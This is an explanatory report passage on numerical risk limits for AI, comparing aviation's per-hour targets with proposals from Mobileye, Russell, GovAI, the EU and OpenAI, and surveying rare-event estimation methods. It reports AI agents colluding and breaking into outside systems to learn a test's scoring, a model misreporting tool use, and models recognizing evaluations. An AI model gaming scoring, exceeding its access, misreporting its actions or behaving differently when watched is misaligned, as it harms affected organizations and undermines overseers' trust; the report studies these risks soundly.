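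Manufacturers can count failed parts from repair records, but they need thorough investigations to learn about a failure's effects, such as how a crew understood a warning or why a fire spread. Many of those investigations are late or missing. IATA found that investigators had completed the reports that international rules require for only 63 percent of accidents from 2019 to 2023. The share ranged from 81 percent in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, to 19 percent in Africa, the region with the highest accident rate.

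## Which numerical safety targets have been proposed for AI systems?

The aviation figure has reached AI most directly through self-driving cars. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed that a self-driving car should cause a death no more than once in a billion hours of driving. For general-purpose AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested a limit on the yearly chance of human extinction. Policy researchers have explained how to set such limits but have not chosen one. The European Union's code of practice and OpenAI's safety rules rely mainly on capability levels and judgment, and neither sets a maximum probability of disaster.

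### Self-driving cars

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from an accident rate, as the British regulators did. They put the chance of a death in one hour of human driving at 10^-6. They assume that society will accept machines as drivers only if this rate falls a thousandfold, to 10^-9 per hour. They call this assumption reasonable but do not derive it.

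According to a footnote, aviation standards and the fatality rate of airbags inspired the estimate. The footnote wrongly describes 10^-9 as the probability that a wing will spontaneously detach in mid-air; the aviation figure does not cover wing strength.

The Mobileye target is also much stricter than aviation's. The British allowed 10^-7 per hour for all of an airliner's systems together, and the Mobileye limit likewise covers every dangerous decision the car might make. But by every account of the British calculation, regulators asked for at most a fourfold improvement on the past, while the Mobileye target requires a thousandfold improvement on human drivers. A car ten times safer than a human driver would prevent nine out of ten deaths and still miss the target by a factor of a hundred.

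One reason to want a lower hourly limit for cars is that people drive far more hours than they fly. If drivers in a large country spend 100 billion hours a year on the road, a rate of 10^-6 fatal accidents per hour would mean 100,000 fatal accidents a year, and a rate of 10^-9 would mean 100. The world's large jets fly far fewer hours, so at 10^-9 per hour they would have one fatal accident in about 13 years.

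Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues did not expect anyone to confirm the figure by driving, just as engineers can't confirm the aviation limit by flying. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They also reject simulation as a substitute, because a simulator that accurately predicted accidents with one version of the software might not model how human drivers react to the next. For example, the new version might do something odd once in 100 million hours that confuses human drivers and causes a crash.

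They split the problem in two. The car's decisions would follow Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules based on the legal duty of care. A car that follows the rules never causes an accident and leaves room for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. Engineers would prove that the software follows the rules, so only errors in what the car perceives would need a probability. The researchers say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to verify that those errors stay within 10^-9 per hour, because at least two independent sensing systems can detect any object.

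The arithmetic is plausible if the systems fail independently. Two systems that each make a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours would both make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing with 95 percent confidence that one system is that reliable takes about 95,000 hours without a dangerous error. But heavy rain could affect both systems at once, and 100,000 hours of data would provide little evidence about joint errors that happen once in ten million hours.

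The target also covers fewer accidents than the human rate it came from. That rate, 10^-6, includes fatal accidents regardless of who was at fault, while the rules only prevent those the self-driving car causes. A car could meet the target and still be in a fatal crash more than once in a billion hours because other drivers ran into it.

### A yearly limit on the chance of extinction

Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, then the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion (quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, 2025). Shortform's summary of a December 2025 podcast interview with him gives the limit as less than one in 100 million a year.

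The strict end of Russell's range is one in a billion per year, while the aviation target is one in a billion per flight hour. Because a year contains 8,760 hours, Russell's figure is about 10^-13 per hour, nearly 9,000 times lower than the limit for a single failure condition on an airliner.

It isn't clear whether the limit applies to each AI system or to all of them together. If the nuclear figure of one meltdown in ten million years applies to each reactor, 400 reactors would have one every 25,000 years on average. A limit of one in a billion for each of a hundred AI systems would allow a total risk of one in ten million, just as aviation's limit on each failure condition allows a higher total for the whole airplane.

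The step from meltdown to extinction is also a matter of judgment. Russell makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, but extinction is worse by a much larger factor. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, a limit of one in ten million per year would mean an expected toll of one death every thousand years. Holding extinction to the same expected toll, with eight billion people alive, would require a limit of about one in eight trillion per year, even without counting people who would have been born later. The strict end of Russell's range is 8,000 times looser than that. He presumably meant his numbers as the least anyone could reasonably demand.

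Russell concludes that today's AI systems are between 100,000 and a million times too dangerous. Both ends of that range imply a current risk of about one in 1,000 per year. The article also gives technology executives' estimates of the chance that AI will catastrophically harm humanity, including 10 percent from Google's Sundar Pichai and 25 percent from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Those estimates have no time limit. A 10 percent chance spread evenly over a century is about one in 1,000 per year, which may be how Russell got his ratio. However, catastrophic harm is a broader category than extinction.

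Russell also wants limits for lesser harms. He told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". Aviation's severity scale sets such levels for failure conditions.

### Risk thresholds with the numbers left blank

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the most detailed discussion of how to choose a limit. "Frontier AI" here means the most capable general-purpose models. The paper cites the FAA's 10^-9 per flight hour as one of several examples from other industries. Its own example of a threshold is that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, but it doesn't propose values for X or Y.

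They separate three kinds of threshold that are easy to confuse:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train a model. It is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.
- A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Developers can test for it, but the harm also depends on who has access to the model and how well society can defend itself.
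- A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. It measures what people care about, but the estimates are unreliable.

Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would first choose a risk threshold, then map the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and then work out which capability would push the risk over that threshold.

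Suppose the threshold is an added chance of one in 10,000 per year that somebody carries out a biological attack with a model's help. If ten groups try each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 100,000. If safeguards stop nine of the groups from getting any help, the developer can release a model that raises the remaining group's chance by up to one in 10,000. The risk threshold can thus be translated into a level of capability and the safeguards required at that level. These numbers are invented, and the number of groups that try would be among the hardest to estimate.

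The threshold has to refer to added risk because biological attacks could happen without AI. Koessler and her colleagues say companies should express the increase in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in a common cause of death is much worse than a 5 percent rise in a rare one. Choosing what to compare against is harder. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can say that its own adds almost nothing to the risk from the other four, though the five together may add a lot.

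They also found that regulators have three main ways to choose an acceptable level of risk. Regulators can look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. They can copy the level used in another industry, which seems to be the most common method. Or they can weigh costs against benefits, which few have done systematically.

By copying one another, many regulators have settled on the same limit for risk to an individual, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. But they have not agreed on a limit for large accidents. The acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10^-6 to 10^-11 per year across industries and countries, so someone looking for a limit to copy for AI could find precedents that differ by a factor of 100,000.

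Maritime regulators used aviation as a model because the industry had good statistics and an excellent safety record. They worked out how much benefit to society justifies a single death in aviation, using company revenues to estimate the benefits, and applied the ratio to ships. Koessler and her colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenues may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

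American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with one limit of about 100 in a million for all three together, to make licensing simpler. The British had faced the same choice with Concorde and chose separate limits.

Aviation's guidance gives each failure condition a single limit, but several industries use two. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public above 10^-4 per year is unacceptable, and one below 10^-6 is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer under such a rule could not stop working on safety as soon as the risk fell below the upper limit.

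*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes how to estimate risks so that they can be compared with a threshold. In probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods that includes the fault tree, an analyst traces the paths from a hazard to the harms it could cause and estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm. The paper modifies the method because AI systems adapt to new contexts and are hard to inspect, and because the analysis has to cover effects on society as well as technical failures. The modified method would estimate how large a risk is, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

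### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2025 code of practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties, and its *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the rules on catastrophic risks.

Companies that sign the code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they don't have to use numbers. A company can call a risk "moderate" or "critical", combine labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or give ranges of percentages and euros. It must then define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It can also choose to include risk estimates in the definition of a tier.

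A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for capabilities that tests missed, and for people getting around the safeguards. The code does not specify how large the margin should be. The FAA's factor-of-three tolerance, by contrast, favors the manufacturer.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out that the code lets companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It only requires them to fix their criteria in advance, so that they can't relax them when a release is due. Two companies could therefore both comply while accepting very different risks, whereas in aviation the regulator sets the limit.

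The only hard number in the European rules is a threshold for computing power. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it. Aviation regulators could keep their number for half a century because a flight hour means much the same in 2026 as it did in 1976, but a given amount of computing power can become a worse measure of a model's relative danger after only a few years.

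### What the developers have set

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could base these thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Koessler and her colleagues examined the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then and found that all three used capability thresholds. OpenAI called its levels "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model could do. The companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was.

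*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, describes the same pattern in three companies' policies. The policies call for evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities, and for the developer to halt development and deployment if its safeguards are insufficient.

OpenAI's actions in August 2026 show how a capability threshold works in practice. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its safety framework. On August 7, OpenAI determined that the model might have such capabilities, and it extended its monitoring to everything Astra did with software tools. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI did not need to estimate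 the probability of an attack before taking these steps, and it was still unsure whether Astra had reached the level.

The numbers in OpenAI's new rules concern how fast people respond. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitoring system raising a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Anyone with access to the logs could check whether staff met these limits, but meeting them does not show how often a dangerous action gets past the monitors. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework at the time.

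On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a further requirement that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI extends the idea from deployment to training.

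OpenAI cites aviation and nuclear power here as examples of rigor but does not adopt their numbers. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. A safety case can include a probability, but its central claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and its writers must define "acceptably".

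By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before its public release. At each stage, staff make a qualitative judgment about whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, and an internal advisory group may review the decision.

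That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also suggested limits that all developers could share, based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain level until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

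International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the chief scientist's plan did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the idea. They said the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can monitor the model, but did not say where the threshold would be. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that OpenAI wants common standards partly to keep cautious developers from losing ground to rivals.

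Perplexity has a practical advantage over a risk estimate, because two laboratories that test their models on the same text can compare results directly. But it measures skill at prediction. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in how likely they are to deceive people or how well their safeguards work, so a limit on perplexity would not be a limit on the probability of harm.

| Proposal | Level and unit | Where the level comes from | Role of aviation |
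|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2017 | 10^-9 deaths per hour of driving | Human rate of 10^-6, cut a thousandfold | Inspiration, in a footnote |
| Russell, 2025 | 10^-8 to 10^-9 chance of extinction per year | An assumed nuclear limit of 10^-7, made 10 to 100 times stricter | None |
| Koessler and colleagues, 2024 | Likelihood and severity of harm, no values | Existing risks, other industries, or costs and benefits | One example among several |
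| European Commission, 2025 | Capability tiers, no values | Each company's own justification | None |
| OpenAI, safety cases, 2026 | Qualitative argument | Evidence about safeguards and training | Example of rigor |
| OpenAI, shared limits, 2026 | Perplexity, no value | Left for developers to agree | None |

### Should the limit be a number?

Supporters of numerical limits argue that a company that releases a model has already accepted some chance of disaster, even if it doesn't say how much. If it had to write down one in 10,000 per year, the public could object, and a regulator could ask why a rival had written one in a million. Koessler and her colleagues think regulators, not companies, are the most legitimate bodies to choose the number.

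A numerical limit also puts different dangers on the same scale. Without realizing it, a company might set its capability threshold for hacking at a point where the yearly chance of a disaster is one in 1,000, and its threshold for biological weapons where the chance is one in 100,000. It would then probably be spending too little on preventing cyberattacks. Estimating both risks would reveal the mismatch even without a fixed limit, but fixing one in advance keeps the company from looking at an estimate and then deciding that it is acceptable. The limit also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, since it doesn't specify how to meet it.

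The main objection to numerical targets is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, experts understand poorly why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Koessler and her colleagues accept this objection, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not settle them.

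A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to divide a risk into stages and give each to a different assessor, so that nobody controls the final estimate. A biological attack might have five stages, from the idea to the release. But small differences in the assessors' estimates multiply. If each assessor gives a stage a 10 percent chance of success, the whole attack has an estimated chance of one in 100,000. If each says 20 percent, it is about one in 3,000. With a limit of one in 10,000, the same model would pass on the first set of estimates and fail on the second, and few people could say with confidence whether 10 or 20 percent was right.

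That example is the strongest argument against using a number as a strict pass mark. Reporting the result as one in 100,000 would make a guess look like a measurement, and a regulator could check it only by making its own guess.

Capability thresholds avoid some of this difficulty because developers can test whether a model crosses them. But someone still has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which depends on the same uncertain estimates. A numerical target also doesn't settle who is responsible for what. General-purpose models have so many uses that a regulator would have to decide which harms count, perhaps only large ones that follow directly from the model's use. People would also disagree about the limit, since it depends on how they value benefits, future generations and caution.

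Uncertainty matters less when the estimate is far from the limit. If Pichai's 10 percent were spread over a century, it would exceed Russell's looser limit by a factor of 100,000. The 10 percent is a personal guess, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a hundred times the limit. A company that claimed to meet the limit would have to explain publicly why its industry's own leaders were so far wrong.

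## Can the same derivation be carried out for AI systems?

A regulator could easily repeat the British arithmetic for AI, but would have to make up most of the inputs. The table compares the inputs that aviation regulators had with their nearest equivalents for general-purpose AI. The last row comes from how manufacturers show compliance, which relies on redundant parts failing independently.

| Step | Airliners | AI systems |
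|---|---|---|
| Accident rate | About 10^-6 severe accidents per hour, from past flights | No catastrophes, and a few serious incidents |
| Share due to the system | About 10 percent | Unclear when a user, a model and a badly secured computer all contribute |
| Failure conditions | An assumed one hundred, found by listing the airplane's functions | No fixed list of functions |
| Exposure | Flight hours | Hours, queries or actions, none of them uniform |
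| Independence | Separate hardware, with studies to find shared causes | Safeguards that often consist of similar models |

### The accident record

British regulators started from a record of crashes. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that Russell and the AI companies worry about, so there is no comparable record for AI. The absence of catastrophes is also weak evidence of safety. By the formula for failure-free tests, t years without an event give 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below 3/t per year. The public has used chatbots built on large language models for almost four years, which rules out only rates above roughly three catastrophes every four years. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the systems would have to stay the same throughout.

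Less severe incidents do occur, and several in 2026 involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

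The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

To turn these four break-ins into a rate, a regulator would need to know how long agents had spent in comparable tests. The rate would be one break-in per 25,000 hours if the total was 100,000 hours, and one per 2.5 million hours if it was ten million. Airlines log their flight hours, so the NTSB could show that the 787's batteries failed hundreds of times as often as Boeing had predicted.

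Even with a good count of hours, the rate would be hard to use. The break-ins happened during hacking tests, and agents doing ordinary office work might break into other companies' computers far less often. None of the break-ins came close to a catastrophe, and nobody knows how many break-ins to expect for each catastrophe.

### The system's share

The British calculation attributed 10 percent of accidents to failures of the airplane's systems and the rest to pilot error, weather and other causes. Accidents involving AI are harder to divide this way. Suppose a criminal asks a model for help with malware, the model complies on the fiftieth attempt, and the malware shuts down a hospital whose computers had a known flaw. The criminal, the model's developer and the hospital could each have prevented the harm.

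The same question applies to the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which attacked real organizations after staff misconfigured the tests. The models' share would be zero if an analyst blamed the configuration and 100% if the analyst blamed the models' actions. The limit is proportional to that share, so this choice affects it as much as the accident rate does.

A regulator could avoid the problem by counting every catastrophe that would not have happened without an AI system. The share would then be 100 percent by definition. But this would make developers responsible for what criminals do with their products, whereas an airplane manufacturer is allowed to assume a trained crew that wants to land safely.

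### A list of failure conditions

Aircraft engineers find failure conditions by working through the airplane's functions. A general-purpose model has no fixed functions to work through, because its users decide what it is for.

The nearest thing to aviation's list of failure conditions is a list of known kinds of misbehavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, tracks 20 of them, including sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of tools. These are closer to the ways a part can fail than to failure conditions, since the harm depends on what happens next. The list also grew after release, because GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which the researchers call calculator hacking. They say an automated audit of simulated conversations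 would have caught this before release, but the behavior was fairly common. Few people drawing up a list in advance would have included agents attacking another company to learn how a test was scored.

Listing outcomes might work better. An airliner has few deadly conditions at the level of the whole aircraft, and a similar list for AI might include a biological weapon attack, a long power grid failure, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Such a list could be short and still fairly complete. The fault trees would be the harder part, because each outcome could come about in many ways and analysts would know only some of them.

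### The unit of exposure

An hour of flight in one airliner is much like an hour in another, but in an hour one copy of an AI model may write a single answer while another takes hundreds of actions on a company's servers. Counting queries instead of hours has the same problem, since one query may ask for a recipe and the next for a week of programming.

Query counts at least show how quickly exposure builds up. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries every day. If each of a million daily queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the average is one harmful answer a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63 percent. At a billion daily queries, the average is a thousand.

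A more basic problem is that the risk falls on different people. If air traffic doubles, the number of crashes doubles, but a passenger's risk per hour stays the same, and people who never fly face almost none. An AI catastrophe could kill people who have never used AI, so under any fixed hourly limit, each person's risk would grow with total use. To hold the yearly risk constant, a regulator would have to tighten the hourly limit every time use increased, whereas aviation regulators have kept 10^-9 for half a century while traffic has multiplied.

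### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how the arithmetic works, and none of them is an estimate or a recommendation. Suppose society tolerates a 10^-3 chance per year of a catastrophe caused by AI. Suppose also that AI systems run for a total of 10^9 hours a year, the equivalent of about 114,000 copies running day and night, and that there are one hundred catastrophic failure conditions. Then

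limit per condition = (tolerated chance per year) / (hours per year × number of conditions)

The total comes to 10^-12 per hour, and each condition gets 10^-14, which is 100,000 times stricter than the 10^-9 limit for an airliner. The starting tolerance is not cautious, since a 10^-3 chance every year adds up to nearly 10 percent over a century.

Testing would take about 3 × 10^14 hours without a failure to show, at 95 percent confidence, that one condition meets the limit. The whole fleet of AI systems would need 300,000 years to accumulate that many hours.

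| Tolerated chance per year | Hours per year | Conditions | Limit per hour for each | Test, in years of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 10^9 | 100 | 10^-14 | 300,000 |
| 10^-3 | 10^9 | 10 | 10^-13 | 30,000 |
| 10^-3 | 10^9 | 1 | 10^-12 | 3,000 |
| 10^-3 | 10^12 | 100 | 10^-17 | 300,000 |
| 10^-2 | 10^9 | 100 | 10^-13 | 30,000 |
| 10^-8 | 10^9 | 100 | 10^-19 | 30 billion |

The number of hours does not affect the last column. A larger fleet collects test hours faster, but its limit is stricter by the same factor, so the length of the test depends only on the yearly chance allowed for each failure condition. In the first row that chance is one in 100,000. At 10^-9 per hour, a failure condition that all the world's large jets shared would occur about once in 13 years, so those jets could complete the three-billion-hour test in 38 years. The AI test takes far longer because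 the example allows a much smaller yearly chance of failure.

The third row also gives the test length for any catastrophe, without dividing the risk among conditions. The last row uses the looser end of Russell's range for extinction, and that test would take more than twice the age of the universe.

The assumed 10^9 hours may be far too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which more than a billion users run agents continuously. Those agents would accumulate 10^9 hours of operation every hour, and the limit for each condition would be about 10^-18.

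### Multiplying safeguards

Aircraft engineers reach 10^-9 by combining parts that they can test, and AI developers could try the same with layers of safeguards. One layer might be training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, another a filter on its answers, and another a second model that monitors what it does. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the case for layers on the assumption that their failures are independent. If each technique has a 0.01 probability of failing, relying on one leaves a 0.01 probability of disaster, while combining five reduces it to 10^-10.

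If 1 percent of any layer's failures also defeat all the other layers, the probability of disaster stays at about 10^-4 no matter how many layers the developer adds. The flight control channels in the imaginary airliner had the same weakness, but the engineers could reduce it by moving a computer to another compartment.

Shared failures seem common among language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, in which Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in five programming languages. Code from different models failed the same tests far more often than it would have if the failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures, though using different models still helped somewhat. Another study cited in *Builder, Defender,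 Breaker* found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favors models similar to itself.

About 700 of 1,200 agents joined the Hugging Face attack. If each had had an independent 1 percent chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they were able to communicate.

Safeguards that contain no AI should be easier to keep independent of the model's failures. The designers of Sizewell B used a hardwired system for the same reason. A model without a network connection cannot attack another company over the internet, however well it reasons. But developers can't remove network access from an agent whose job is to work online.

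### What researchers can measure

Since 2024, researchers have developed ways to estimate how often language models do rare things, without waiting for the event to happen. Most use importance sampling. The researcher samples from an altered model, or from altered inputs, that produce the event more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as a thousandth of one. In symbols, if p(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that the altered one does, the estimate is the average over the altered model's answers of

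p(y) / q(y) if y is an example of the event, and 0 if it is not

The estimate is right on average, provided the altered model can produce every answer that counts. It becomes unstable if the altered model rarely gives answers that the original gives fairly often, because a few samples then get very large weights.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied very small models with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) would be a particular one. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to measure these probabilities and chose targets between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They then allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, and a method that extrapolated from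 the model's internal activity also beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton point out that single-token outputs are unrealistic, since the behavior people worry about involves long chains of text or action.

Their importance sampling methods could also fail badly. These methods need to find at least one input that triggers the event, and for the rarest targets they sometimes found none and estimated the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted the results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They propose a score that handles zeros and can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates. With a heavy penalty on underestimates, the extrapolation method often beat their own more balanced one, because its errors were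 mostly overestimates. That bias may be desirable in an audit of catastrophic risks.

Yang and colleagues moved to larger models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. They retrained a copy of each model to produce a chosen event more often, then sampled from the copy. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a particular token in a short output. For events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, about 1,100 samples gave estimates within a factor of ten of the truth 95 percent of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. For events rarer than 10^-7, with only 128 samples, the error at the same 95 percent level averaged a factor of 16. Even including the 38,400 samples used to train each altered copy, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling.

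Researchers could check these estimates because a model assigns a probability to every token at each step, which gives a shortcut to the true answer. There is no such shortcut for finding the probability that an agent will delete a company's database.

Other methods are still appearing. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics that explore outputs by making many small changes to them, though in Yang and colleagues' comparison its sampler found no examples of events with probability below about 10^-5. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids training an altered model and instead repeatedly shifts sampling toward partial answers that seem to be heading for the event.

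Angell and colleagues studied harmful answers instead of single tokens. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. By steering the models toward unsafe answers and correcting for the steering, they could estimate probabilities near 10^-4 from 500 samples, ten to twenty times fewer than plain sampling needs. The method requires access to the model's internals and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

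Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated how likely each of many test prompts was to produce a harmful answer, and looked at how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of prompts. If p is the highest probability among n prompts, then -ln(-ln p) rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of n. They fitted a line to the ten worst prompts in a small test and extended it to larger n.

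The researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts, and 86 percent of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low. The researchers extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would take six.

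Williams and colleagues at OpenAI instead take real past ChatGPT conversations, remove the last reply and have the new model write a replacement. They forecast the rate of each kind of misbehavior from how often it appears in these replies, then compare the forecast with the actual rate after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has begun using the method in its safety reviews. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, was 1.7 cases per 100,000, while the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they were better for the behaviors that changed most.

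| Work | What it estimated | How rare | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | A chosen next token, in tiny models | 10^-9 to 10^-5 | Better than plain sampling, but some estimates were zero |
| Yang and colleagues | Mostly a chosen token in a short output, in small models | Down to 10^-9 | Within a factor of about 16 for the rarest events |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers to a given request | About 10^-4 | Close to estimates from 10,000 samples |
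| Jones and colleagues | The risk at 90,000 prompts, from 900 | Up to 100 times beyond the test | Within a factor of 10 in 86% of misuse forecasts |
| Williams and colleagues | 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT | Around 10^-5 | Mostly within a factor of 2 to 5, at worst 21 |

If an hour of use contains 100 responses, the limit of 10^-14 per hour in the illustrative calculation is 10^-16 per response. That is ten million times smaller than the smallest probability verified in the table, and the verified events were particular tokens appearing in small models. Williams and colleagues say that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10 percent.

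### When the test does not match the use

These estimates are informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use and the test inputs resemble real ones. Aviation engineers also worry about whether tests match real use, as the tests of the 787's battery show, but an AI model, unlike a battery, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Language models can often tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, against 5.38 percent of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file named solution.py were among the clues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple statistical classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the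 internal activity of six models, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's output so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

A model that recognizes a test may behave well because it is being watched or, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out, behave badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In the second case, the test overstates the risk, unless the supposed simulation is connected to real computers.

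A model that can recognize a test does not necessarily act on that knowledge. In Williams and colleagues' data, models reasoned openly about being in an alignment test in 1 to 27 percent of such tests, far less often than the detector could identify the tests. In the worst case, a model misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real. If it recognizes 98.9 percent of tests, only 1.1 percent of the test hours count, and the 3 × 10^14 hours needed become about 2.7 × 10^16. If it recognizes every test, no amount of testing is enough.

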